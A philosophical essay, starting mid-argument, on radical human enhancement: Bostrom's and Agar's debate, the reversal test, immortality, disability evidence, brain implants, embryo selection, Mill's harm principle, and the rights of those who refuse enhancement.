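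Enhanced people would be our children and neighbours, not outsiders. On Grau's everyday understanding of "human", most of them would plainly count, even if Nicholas Agar is right that the most radical changes would be bad for them. The greater risk is that they would exclude us. If "they matter more to us" were enough to justify anything, enhanced people could say it about one another, and so could machines. Savulescu's alternative, which bases moral status on the qualities of persons and lets it come in degrees, isn't reassuring either. According to Grau, Savulescu accepts that, on this view, smarter people have more of a right to live.

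Ordinary humans therefore have a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to want limits on partiality that bind whoever is strongest. Carlsmith suggests that we try to be creatures that aliens wouldn't be afraid to create, and we would want a superintelligence to try to be that kind of creature too.

Citizens who refuse the AI government pass this test if they would also refuse to give the same permanent power to an equally wise and kind human being. In that case they object to any ruler having such power, which isn't speciesism. If they would accept the human, they are rejecting the machine for what it is, like the voters who won't have a black mayor.

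## Whether radical enhancement would be good for the person enhanced

An enhancement could be safe, cheap and freely chosen and still leave the person worse off. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that even very large enhancements need not make people worse off. He sets aside cost, side effects and social consequences, and asks only whether the change could be good for the person enhanced.

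Bostrom counts a being as posthuman if it far exceeds today's humans in at least one of three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and jokes), and enjoying life and responding appropriately to other people. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive now could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Bloggs, but if Bloggs slowly turned into Haydn and lost his memories, aims and personality on the way, he might no longer exist to benefit from the change.

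### Growing up

Bostrom's evidence that greater capacities would be good for us comes mainly from people who are well placed to judge. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which researchers asked how much time the patients would give up in return for excellent health. About 41% wouldn't give up any, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who spoke for the patients had guessed that they would give up much more. Bostrom reasons that if frail people of 90 want to go on living, healthy people of 90 would have even more reason to. He also thinks that gifted musicians are keener than the rest of us to become more musical, though he admits that they may be gifted because they were already keen. The patients' answers are good evidence that another healthy year is worth having at any age people now reach, but much weaker evidence that a four-hundredth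 year would be.

A longer healthy life doesn't threaten anyone's identity. A woman who learned that a doctor would stop her ageing overnight might worry that the treatment would fail, but she wouldn't fear that its success would be the end of her. Changes to thought and emotion are harder, and Bostrom lists seven conditions under which a person would most clearly survive them:

- her new abilities add to the old ones instead of replacing them;
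- the changes come gradually;
- she chooses each step freely and competently;
- she can still use her old abilities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits her own understanding of her life.

He doesn't insist on all seven, because we don't demand as much of people who emigrate or change their religion.

Children already go through a change this large. They become far better at thinking, but they lose some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent, and forget most of what it was like to be small. Yet we don't think growing up is bad for them. Bostrom adds that if people usually went on to become posthuman, we would see it as a misfortune when somebody didn't.

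That last step is weaker than the rest, because a society's opinion of a change it was used to would be poor evidence of whether the change is good. If people usually lost all interest in strangers at 40, doctors might well try to cure anyone who kept it. The comparison with childhood is also imperfect. A child can learn something about adulthood from adults, who were once children, but nobody has yet been posthuman.

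Someone might also object that a clover does well by thriving as a clover and would gain nothing by becoming a rhododendron. Bostrom replies that plants have interests only figuratively, while people care about things. A farmer has reason to look after her crops while she is a farmer, but that doesn't give her a reason to stay a farmer.

### Valuing what we are

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks the clover objection is stronger than Bostrom allows. He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps a person within or close to the present human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take her far beyond Einstein's intellect or Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. His reason is a principle he calls species-relativism, which holds that experiences properly valued by members of one species "may lack value for the members of ..." (quoted in Blackford 2021, *Destiny and Desire*). On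 this view, a posthuman life might be splendid for posthuman beings and still give us no reason to want it.

Agar points out that dogs can smell far more than we can, yet we don't feel obliged to adopt any of their values. He asks why we should treat beings with better intellects differently. Bostrom replied in a letter collected in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007). He agrees that we needn't defer to posthuman beings, who might be morally corrupt despite their intellect. But he thinks our own values already require capacities we lack. People want to avoid cancer and dementia, and they still want to at 70. He calculates that if medicine ended lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed as common as they are now, people would live for about a thousand years on average.

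That is a good answer about health, and Agar counts eliminating horrible diseases as a value everybody shares. It works less well for other capacities, because people often value an activity partly for its difficulty. Agar's example is chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov. A player with that power on a chip in her head would win more games, but would miss what Kasparov gained from developing his talent over many years. In a sceptical review of Agar's 2014 book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, a philosopher replies that there would still be room for ingenuity unless the chip held every possible game. Perhaps so, but Agar is right that a better result can come from a worse activity. People who love climbing mountains, for example, don't want a lift to the top. This gives a chess player a reason to refuse the chip, but not to refuse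 a better memory for everything else.

Agar's other main worry is that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people judge it. In the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories but lose love and ambition. They assure everyone that life is better this way, but their satisfaction is no reason to want the change. The reviewer answers that Romans might have said the same about Christians, and segregationists about the civil rights movement. This is a fair warning against trusting our horror at a change, but some transformations really are bad, and the reply doesn't help anybody recognise them in advance.

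Blackford thinks Agar's argument depends mostly on this problem and very little on species. Human values differ a great deal from person to person, and some people value escaping human limits. People also commonly make choices that will change their values, such as having children or joining the army. Radical enhancement is different because nobody has done it before. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to become something she has seen. The first radically enhanced people would be adventurers, like a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" with no definite idea of who she will be when she returns.

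He therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, with time to take stock between them. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, also defends moderate enhancement as a path to the radical kind. This is sensible, because people who have taken a step can tell the rest of us what it was like. It doesn't remove the problem altogether, because a person's values could drift a little at each step, with each new self approving of the next, until she became someone her first self would have dreaded. Reversible steps, and friends who haven't taken them, would help her notice the drift.

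### Turning the argument on machines

James Hughes was one of the four transhumanists whom Agar criticised by name in *Humanity's End* (2010). In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still rejects Agar's argument as a case against gradual, democratically regulated enhancement, but accepts it as a case against building superintelligent machines. Agar feared beings whose powers we couldn't understand and who would see their interests as separate from ours. Even if they meant well, we would be living under their rule. Hughes thinks AI companies are trying to make such beings.

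Hughes argues that enhanced people would still belong to human society. A woman who gets a neural implant for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Machine minds could be far stranger than anything mammals have evolved into, and even their makers can't see how they work. Hughes proposes a "conservative immigration policy" for them, under which democratic governments would decide whether to admit them, study their values and conduct, and extend their legal status as they earned trust. He has argued for decades that moral status shouldn't depend on species, but he denies that widening the moral circle means letting each newcomer "murder or subjugate" those already inside.

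Hughes is right that relationships matter more here than biology. His contrast between people who change gradually and machines that arrive "all at once" is weaker, because companies also release AI systems in successive versions, and many small changes to a person can add up to a large one. Agar asked whether enhanced people would endanger others, and whether someone who enhanced herself would lose things she had reason to value. Hughes applies only the first worry to machines. The second doesn't apply to a machine built from scratch, because nobody becomes that machine.

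### Is 80 the best age to die?

Many people who wouldn't want to live to 150 can't explain why their present lifespan is about the right length. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to test whether such a preference rests on a reason or only on familiarity.

Suppose a man thinks that healthy lives of 100 years would be worse than lives of 80, because people would lose their sense of urgency. Bostrom and Ord would ask him whether lives of 60 years would be better still. If he says yes, he is at least consistent. If he says no, he thinks 80 is better than both shorter and longer lives. Most lengths wouldn't have that property, and nothing that produced our present lifespan, including evolution and sanitation, aimed at the length that makes life best. So the burden is on him to explain what is special about 80. If he can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, an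 irrational preference for things as they are.

Psychologists and economists have found this bias toward the status quo in more ordinary choices. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60% wanted to keep it, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58% wanted to keep their service, and 6% chose the reliable one.

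The man could respond to the challenge in several ways. He could say that evolution has already found the best lifespan, but Allen Buchanan's point that natural selection does not optimize for our welfare counts against that. He could point to the difficulty of redesigning pensions and careers. That difficulty is real, but people would face it only once, while the gain in lifespan would be permanent. He could appeal to unknown risks, but he would then have to show that they outweigh the unknown benefits. Bostrom and Ord also consider the view that we have no duty to create different, better-off people, but this doesn't help him much here, since a person who lives to 100 is the same person who would have died at 80.

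George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to its own argument. In *Beyond Therapy*, its members worried that longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether Americans ought to roll back some of the past century's gains in lifespan. They then wrote that they wouldn't favour shorter lives, and denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject there.

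The double reversal test is meant to deal with costs and risks as well. Suppose a pollutant is going to cut healthy lives from 80 years to 60, and doctors can permanently slow everyone's ageing by just enough to bring them back to 80. Most people would want the treatment. Decades later the pollutant disappears, and without further action people will live to 100. Almost nobody would say they should take up heavy smoking to get back to 80. Anyone who rejects that option prefers a world of 100-year lives, with all its costs and risks, to one of 80-year lives, and it is hard to see why they should object to reaching that world directly.

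The smoking makes this clever argument look stronger than it is, because people recoil from deliberately poisoning themselves, whatever they think about the best length of life. If the treatment were a daily pill instead of a permanent change, they could return to a lifespan of 80 years just by stopping it, and that wouldn't seem so absurd. Most of them would probably keep taking the pill, as Bostrom and Ord need them to, but the example should be about that choice.

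The tests can't show that a longer life is always better. Bostrom and Ord grant that making everyone four inches taller might be pointless, because clothes and doorways fit us as we are. They think Michael Sandel may pass the test on genetic enhancement, because he seems to want parents to have less control over their children than they have now, not just to stop them gaining more. They also say, in a footnote, that the test is less conclusive about very large changes. Even if 80 years isn't the best lifespan, the best one might be anywhere between 80 and 1,000, so the test supports trying 100 but gives little guidance about lifespans near 1,000.

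The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that preferring what we already have can be rational rather than a bias, if G. A. Cohen was right that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist. A man may love his family home without thinking it the best possible house. This defence suits refusing enhancements that would replace a person's character or attachments, but it is hard to apply to refusing a longer life, because someone who lives longer gets to keep what she loves.

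### Would a very long life be worth living?

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against living forever in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The paper is named after a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir of life at 42 and has stayed that age for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

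Williams thinks death is bad for people who have what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up. These desires give us a reason to stay alive, whereas others, such as wanting lunch, depend on our being alive. But he thinks an endless life would eventually use up our categorical desires. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to a woman like her will already have happened. If her character keeps changing, she has little reason now to look forward to the pleasures of the person she will become.

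As Blackford reports, the philosopher Richard Momeyer replied that the world is varied enough to keep supplying new experiences, and that repetition isn't always boring, because appetites for food and sex return. The second point doesn't fully answer Williams, since an appetite for food isn't a reason to go on living. Curiosity and love are better reasons, and they often grow stronger as people exercise them. Martha Nussbaum has suggested that the fear of boredom reflects Williams's temperament more than the nature of immortality.

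An argument about eternity doesn't show that 200 years would be too long. Elina was also able to stop extending her life, and she did. Bostrom observes that people could have the ability to live much longer and still be able to stop, so those who turned out like her wouldn't be trapped. Her story supports making sure that people have that choice, but it's a poor reason to make everybody die at 80.

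Nussbaum had raised a different problem in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal and ageless if he stays with her, but he chooses to go home to a wife who will grow old. Nussbaum thinks readers are right to want him to leave, because much of what we admire makes sense only for beings with needs and limits. Gods who can't be hurt can't be brave, and a race between runners who never tire would lose much of its point. She still thinks people can go beyond themselves by loving or understanding better than they did before, and can reasonably try to put off death. But she rejects the wish to leave the human condition behind altogether, as if the life of another kind of being would be better for us.

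Nussbaum's argument is strongest against invulnerability, which few enhancements would bring. A woman who never aged could still drown, lose a friend or fall in love with someone who didn't want her. Bostrom makes the same reply, that posthuman beings could be vulnerable, dependent and limited too. And some of the virtues Nussbaum has in mind are valuable because there are dangers to face. We can admire those virtues, as we admire firefighters' courage, without wanting the dangers to continue.

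Sport and games are different because their difficulty is the point, and enhancement could remove it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom takes this problem further than most of his critics have. He imagines a world in which machines can do everything better than people can, and people can alter their own minds and bodies. People would first lose the need to work, and then the reason for much of their leisure. There is less reason to go running if a pill keeps you just as fit, or to spend years learning Japanese if you can install it. Altering the brain further could stop people from feeling bored, though boredom might still be a fitting response to their lives.

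Bostrom thinks that such lives could still contain great pleasure, rich experience and activities pursued for their own sake. People could also give themselves purposes, as golfers do when they accept rules that forbid carrying the ball to the hole. And they could have purposes because of one another. If your friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, a better song by a machine won't do. This last answer is the most convincing, because it gives you a task that only you can do. But the task would disappear if your friend altered her mind to be just as happy with the machine's song. People who could change anything about themselves might therefore have good reasons to leave some things alone. Like Odysseus, they would be able to choose those limits, whereas we have no choice about ageing.

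### Do limits make life better?

Pope Leo's claim that people often flourish through their limitations is partly empirical, and psychologists have collected relevant evidence. Much of that evidence shows that people live well with limits. Defenders of human nature often infer from this that the limits make people's lives better, which is a separate claim.

Healthy people tend to underestimate how good life with a disability can be. The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for "The Disability Paradox" (1999), and 54% of those with serious, persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. This is evidence against the assumption that such lives are miserable. But the researchers spoke to people who had agreed to be interviewed, and had no measure of how satisfied the same people would have been without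 their disabilities.

Richard Lucas (2007) used large German and British surveys that question the same people year after year. He followed 679 Germans for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for somewhat shorter periods. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to between roughly the 34th and the 10th percentile, and it recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), also using British data, found more recovery, of between 30% and 50% of the initial drop. Neither result shows how much of the harm came from the disability itself and how much from losing a job or living among inaccessible buildings. The results also don't apply to people disabled from birth, who never lost an ability. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that being disabled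 does not in itself make a person worse off, only different. These figures can't refute her, but they also don't suggest that acquiring a limit usually improves a life.

Ageing shows a similar pattern. Bostrom cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries, in which satisfaction with life rose slightly from people's twenties to their eighties. Good moods became rarer with age. But in a study of people aged 70 to 103, good moods became more common with age once the researchers allowed for poor health. Old people seem to be content in spite of their ailments, and might feel better without them. The study compared people of different ages at one time, though, so the oldest may have been an unusually cheerful group of survivors.

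Evidence that hardship makes people wiser or closer to one another would best support Leo. Many survivors of illness and disaster say that it did, and psychologists call this post-traumatic growth. However, most studies ask people to look back and estimate how much they have changed. Patricia Frazier and colleagues (2009) instead questioned students twice, a couple of months apart, and 122 of them went through something traumatic in between. How much those students believed they had grown was largely unrelated to how much their answers had changed. The sample was small and young, and a couple of months may have been too short to detect slower growth.

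Mark Seery and colleagues (2010) found that, among 2,398 American adults, people who reported some past adversity had better self-reported mental health than people who reported a lot or none. A little hardship may toughen people, as the researchers suggest, but the participants had to remember their hardships, and those who reported none may have been unusual in other ways. Judith Mangelsdorf and colleagues (2019) reviewed 122 studies that followed people over time and found gains in self-esteem and relationships after both happy and painful events, with no general sign that the gains were larger after painful ones. In most of the studies with a comparison group, people who hadn't been through the event changed about as much.

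There is fair evidence that people can live well within limits, and some evidence that moderate difficulty does people good. But there is very little evidence that a fixed human limit, such as ageing, is the kind of difficulty that helps, and people who lived to 150 would still face plenty of other difficulties.

This research also gives transhumanists a reason for caution, because if people partly get used to losing an ability, they may also get used to gaining one. A study by Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) found that 22 lottery winners were hardly happier than 22 of their neighbours, at 4.0 against 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5. That study was tiny, and a much larger Swedish study in 2020 found that winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller. The healthy office workers who buy the speech implant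 might be delighted for a month and then take it for granted, as they now do a keyboard. That would weaken the case for enhancing thought to make people happier, although someone may also want to understand more for its own sake. It would do much less to weaken the case for longer healthy lives, because a woman of 90 who has got used to being well still has the extra years.

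## Who may choose enhancement, and what happens to those who refuse

A woman can benefit from an enhancement only if it exists, the law allows it and she can afford it. If her colleagues get it and she doesn't want it, she may be worse off for refusing.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Brain implants restore some speech and movement to a small number of people with severe paralysis. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, a man in his forties with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Software turns his attempts to speak into text, which a synthetic version of his old voice can read aloud. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaged 56 words a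 minute and kept a full-time job. Healthy people speak at around 150 words a minute, so the office workers in the speech implant case would still produce text faster by dictating.

China approved an implant called NEO for sale in March 2026. It detects signals from just outside the brain's outer membrane and drives a glove that helps people with spinal injuries to grip. In a trial with 32 participants, 81.3% had a clearly better bare-handed grip a year after surgery, according to Yicai's *上海首例NEO脑机接口植入患者术后两周年，他的生活有了哪些变化？* (2026). One participant trained for about an hour and a half a day, so the implant may not account for all of the improvement. By 5 December, surgeons had fitted 14 commercial NEO devices and about 120 people in China had lived with some kind of brain implant for over a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum*. In the United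 States, Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people by late November, when regulators let it begin the kind of trial that could lead to approval, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

These trials enrol people who are seriously ill or injured. The longest safety record comes from an American programme, BrainGate, which followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) report in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that the device caused 68 adverse events in that time, about one per person every six months. Half were skin problems around the implant, and six were serious. That is a lot of risk to take on for faster typing, though many people would accept it to speak again.

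The couple at the IVF clinic could already buy something like the ranking they want. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that the American company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of an embryo's height, body mass index and intelligence. These predictions use polygenic scores, which add up the tiny statistical effects of many genetic variants.

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates the most that parents could gain, assuming an ideal score that accounts for 14% of the variation in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 15 points, so the score's standard deviation would be the square root of 14% times 15, or about 5.6 points. Siblings differ less than strangers, which reduces this to about 4. The best of ten embryos would on average score about one and a half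 standard deviations above the average, a gain of about 6 points. By the same calculation, the couple's six embryos would give them about 5 points, or about 3 with a weaker score that already existed. When people retake an IQ test after a month, their result changes by 8 points on average.

Other estimates are both higher and lower than this. In *Cell* in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available. Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over a random pick is about 7. All these figures are averages from models, because nobody has yet followed children chosen this way into adulthood. Karavani's team did study 28 large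 families with grown children, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven.

*Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) explains that Britain, Australia and France let parents select embryos only to avoid disease. The United States mostly leaves the choice of embryo to parents and clinics.

Lawmakers have been much stricter about heritable editing, in which doctors would change an embryo's genes and then start a pregnancy. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) looked for policies in 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison, and China later made such editing a crime. In the United States, a clause in the annual budget laws has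 stopped the drug regulator from considering any application since 2015, so a future Congress could end the ban by leaving the clause out.

### Mill and the case for free choice

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for letting adults make such choices themselves. According to the harm principle in *On Liberty*, society may force an adult to do something, or stop him, only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Under this principle, if a man wants a risky implant, his friends may argue with him, but the government may not stop him for his own sake.

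Mill thought people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do. The man with the speech implant, for example, first voiced his words as well as he could, then switched to mouthing them silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50, although in tests the software decoded silent speech slightly less accurately. Only he could judge whether the extra mistakes were worth it. Mill also valued "experiments in living" because other people can learn from them, and nobody will know what an enhanced life is like until someone tries one.

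The principle is harder to apply when one person's choice puts another at a disadvantage. Suppose a typist buys a brain implant and wins a promotion that her colleague would otherwise have had. Mill wouldn't have let the colleague stop her. He accepted that anyone who succeeds in a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, and thought society should step in only against methods such as fraud or force. That seems right for examinations, but it is less clearly right when the colleague may need brain surgery to keep up.

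### Ana and Ben

In a hypothetical case, Ana and Ben compete for the same work, and each can buy an implant. Its drawbacks, counting money, pain and risk, total 2. If only one buys it, the buyer gains an advantage worth 5 and the other loses 5. If both buy it, the advantages cancel out. In a second version, the implant also improves the buyer's health by 4.

| Who buys | Advantage only | Advantage and health benefit |
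|---|---|---|
| Neither | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| Only Ana | Ana 3, Ben −5 | Ana 7, Ben −5 |
| Both | Ana −2, Ben −2 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

In the version without the health benefit, the implant takes Ana from 0 to 3 if Ben doesn't buy one, and from −5 to −2 if he does. She should buy it either way, and so should Ben. They both end at −2, worse off than if neither had bought it, although each made a free and sensible choice.

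With the health benefit, both end at 2, so the technology has done them good. But suppose Ben refuses because he doesn't want anyone operating on his brain. He is still at −5, which is 5 worse than before Ana bought hers and 7 worse than if he had bought one too. Ethicists call this kind of pressure implicit coercion. One can object that coercion requires a threat, and that Ben never had a right to Ana's staying as she was. "Coercion" may be the wrong word, but Ben has still lost 5 because Ana bought hers.

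A ban would help Ana and Ben in the first version by raising each of them from −2 to 0, but in the second it would leave each of them 2 worse off. A law that made the advantage smaller would work in both. Suppose the law stops employers from favouring people with implants, and the advantage falls from 5 to 1. Without a health benefit, the implant now costs more than the advantage is worth, so neither buys it. With the health benefit, anyone who wants the implant still gains by buying it, and Ben loses only 1 by refusing.

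Mill described this kind of problem in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He imagined factory workers who would all be better off with a nine-hour day than a ten-hour one, though each would earn more by working the extra hour if the others stopped at nine. He thought they might need a law to get what they themselves wanted. Such a law can respect people's choices because it doesn't assume that anyone else knows what is good for them.

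The example considers only Ana and Ben. If an implant gave surgeons steadier hands, patients would benefit even if no surgeon gained an advantage over another. So before a government restricts an enhancement, it needs to know how much of the benefit comes from being ahead of other people. Places at a famous university are an extreme case, since the university won't admit more students just because more applicants have carefully chosen genes. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses embryo-screening companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

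### Choosing for a child

Mill was writing about adults who choose for themselves. Julian Savulescu's "Procreative Beneficence" (2001) argues that parents who can select among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life, given the information they have. If two embryos seem alike except that one has a gene for asthma, he thinks it would be odd to choose between them by tossing a coin. He applies the same reasoning to traits that aren't diseases, including intelligence.

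Savulescu presents this as a moral reason for parents to weigh, and he doesn't want the law to enforce it. In 2002, newspapers reported that a deaf American couple had used sperm from a deaf friend because they hoped for a deaf child. Savulescu thought deafness was a disadvantage, but he defended the couple's freedom to choose.

The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, objected that people who select against a disability let one trait stand for the whole person, rejecting a possible child about whom they know almost nothing else. Savulescu's supporters can reply that parents who avoid asthma needn't think less of people who have it, just as a woman who takes folic acid during pregnancy needn't despise people with spina bifida. This is a good defence of parents who want to spare a child pain, but a weaker defence of the clinic's single-trait ranking.

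The philosopher Robert Sparrow found a deeper problem. A child's prospects depend partly on how other people treat her. In a racist society, a child with paler skin can expect better jobs and fewer insults, so Savulescu's principle seems to give parents a reason to choose her. The review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* names skin tone among the traits that screening can cover, so the example isn't far-fetched. Savulescu can answer that we should get rid of the prejudice instead. Most people would agree, but then parents shouldn't always choose the child with the best prospects. Disability critics can add that, by the same reasoning, we should build more ramps and teach more people sign language.

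The principle is most convincing for diseases that would cause a child great pain however kindly people treated her. It gives the couple at the clinic very little reason to use the ranking, and parents who ignore it aren't neglecting their child. The child might gain a few IQ points, but it isn't clear that this makes anyone's life better. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* warns that screening can also give parents false expectations, which their child would have to live with. Savulescu himself co-wrote *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection* (Polyakov, Amor and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle calls the technique "not ready for prime time".

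### The right to non-adoption

Ben is free to refuse the implant, but that freedom is worth little if he can't earn a living afterwards. David Orban, a futurist who has long argued for human enhancement, proposes a "right to non-adoption" for people like Ben. In *Where the Pope is right about AI*, he says that people can already remain as they are, but perhaps not with dignity, so he wants them to have "the right to remain dignified while not choosing enhancement". Under morphological freedom, no one may force an implant on Ben, but Orban's right would also require other people to help him live with dignity without one.

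Employers would have to help protect people who refuse enhancement. Since 2008, American law has barred employers from using genetic information when they hire or dismiss people, and a similar law could cover implants, with exceptions for jobs that require one. But if a firm paid by the page, Ben would still earn less than Ana, so he might also need financial support.

Someone who refuses an implant would need to be able to see a doctor or file taxes without one. Norway offers a precedent, since it requires most shops to accept cash although few customers use it. The cost per user of keeping such an alternative rises as fewer people need it, and a government looking for savings will be tempted to close it just when the last refusers depend on it most.

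The right should also protect people who want to stop. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used an implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. She gave it up after her control of it became unreliable. An office worker who had forgotten how to type would face a much milder version of her problem. People can't freely give up a device unless someone will remove it safely and they have another way to do what it did.

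A tax on the advantage from implants could pay for the right to refuse them, and it would discourage people from buying implants just to get ahead. A libertarian would object that Ana shouldn't have to pay for Ben's dislike of surgery, because he should bear the consequences of his own preferences. But in the version with the health benefit, Ana is at 7 if only she buys the implant. She could give Ben 5, returning him to 0, and still have 2, the same as if he had bought one too. Without the health benefit, she has only 3, which is not enough to compensate him.

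The right to refuse enhancement has limits. It lets people refuse only for themselves, so it doesn't cover the parents Orban mentions, who would keep their children from getting modern medical treatment. It also wouldn't entitle a pilot to keep flying if she refused an implant that prevented crashes. Under the harm principle, an airline could ground her, but she would still have a right to a decent life.

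### People who can't get it

Someone who can't afford the implant is in Ben's position without having chosen it. Subsidies would help if the implant improved people's health, since everyone could then reach 2. If it offered only an advantage over other people, subsidizing it for everyone would bring them all to −2.

Approval alone doesn't get a treatment to everybody who needs it. Deep brain stimulation, in which an implant sends electrical pulses into the brain, has been on sale in the United States since 1997 and has helped more than 244,000 people worldwide. Yet *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1% to 2% of eligible American patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor have the operation each year. The paper attributes the gap to factors such as fear of the risks, not doubts about whether it works. If so, even free implants wouldn't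 reach everybody, and some of those left out would never have had the risks properly explained to them.

D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. The advantage is small now, and expensive schools probably do more to separate rich children from poor ones. But the advantage could grow if genetic predictions improved and the same families bought every new enhancement as it came out.

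### What people tell pollsters

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56% thought it would be a bad idea, and the rest weren't sure. Yet 77% favoured implants that helped paralysed people to move. They were evenly split on editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease, with 30% in favour and 30% against. Almost three-quarters thought most parents would feel pressure to have this done if it became common.

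Public approval of embryo screening also depends on its purpose. Rémy Furrer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,435 American adults and found that 77% approved of polygenic screening for physical health conditions, but only 36% for behavioural traits, a category that included intelligence.

Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked 6,823 Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF, and that a free and safe service could raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. About 38% said they were likely to use embryo screening for this, and 28% said the same of gene editing. Participants were more willing when the researchers told them that most other people used the service. This is some evidence of implicit coercion, though participants might also have taken the service's popularity as a sign that it worked.

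These were all American surveys about hypothetical products. The condition "free and safe" also removes two of the main reasons to refuse, so the share of real IVF patients who would pay is probably below 38%. Still, the surveys suggest that many people who dislike a technology in general would consider using it for their own children, especially if their neighbours did.

### What majorities may decide

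If Mill was right, the 56% who think brain chips would be bad for society couldn't justify banning them just because they dislike the idea. They could justify limiting the race between people like Ana and Ben, since that would help even those who want an implant. They couldn't justify requiring everyone to have one in order to make the country richer.

In 2008, British lawmakers barred clinics from preferring an embryo known to have a serious disability over one without it. Deaf campaigners objected. The rule is hard to justify as protection for the deaf child, because choosing a different embryo means that child is never born. The majority wrote its own view of deafness into law, and the deaf people who disagreed were too few to outvote it.

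Leaving everything to parents isn't neutral either. Munday and Savulescu point out that without regulation, the ethical questions are left to the market. They would limit selection according to how much a trait affects well-being. That is a better test than whether doctors call something a disease, but someone still has to define well-being, and disabled people should be among those who do.

People who haven't been born can't vote or consent, whether parents edit genes or leave them alone, so the most important consideration is how easily later generations could undo the decision. They could repeal a ban quickly, but an edit might have passed to thousands of descendants before anyone noticed a problem. Most couples who risk passing on a single-gene disease can already avoid doing so by choosing an unaffected embryo. For now, a ban on heritable editing therefore places a heavy burden on few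 families and leaves the decision open.

### When a few companies choose first

A company can build an AI that changes everyone's life without the consent a surgeon needs to put an implant in one person's head. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The non-profits argue that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable", and they cite the companies' own warnings that AI could one day destroy humanity.

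The case relies on California's unfair competition law. The non-profits say several practices break it, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). That report appeared the day after the filing, when no court had ruled and no company had filed a response. A judge may well decide that a law about business practices can't support so large a ban.

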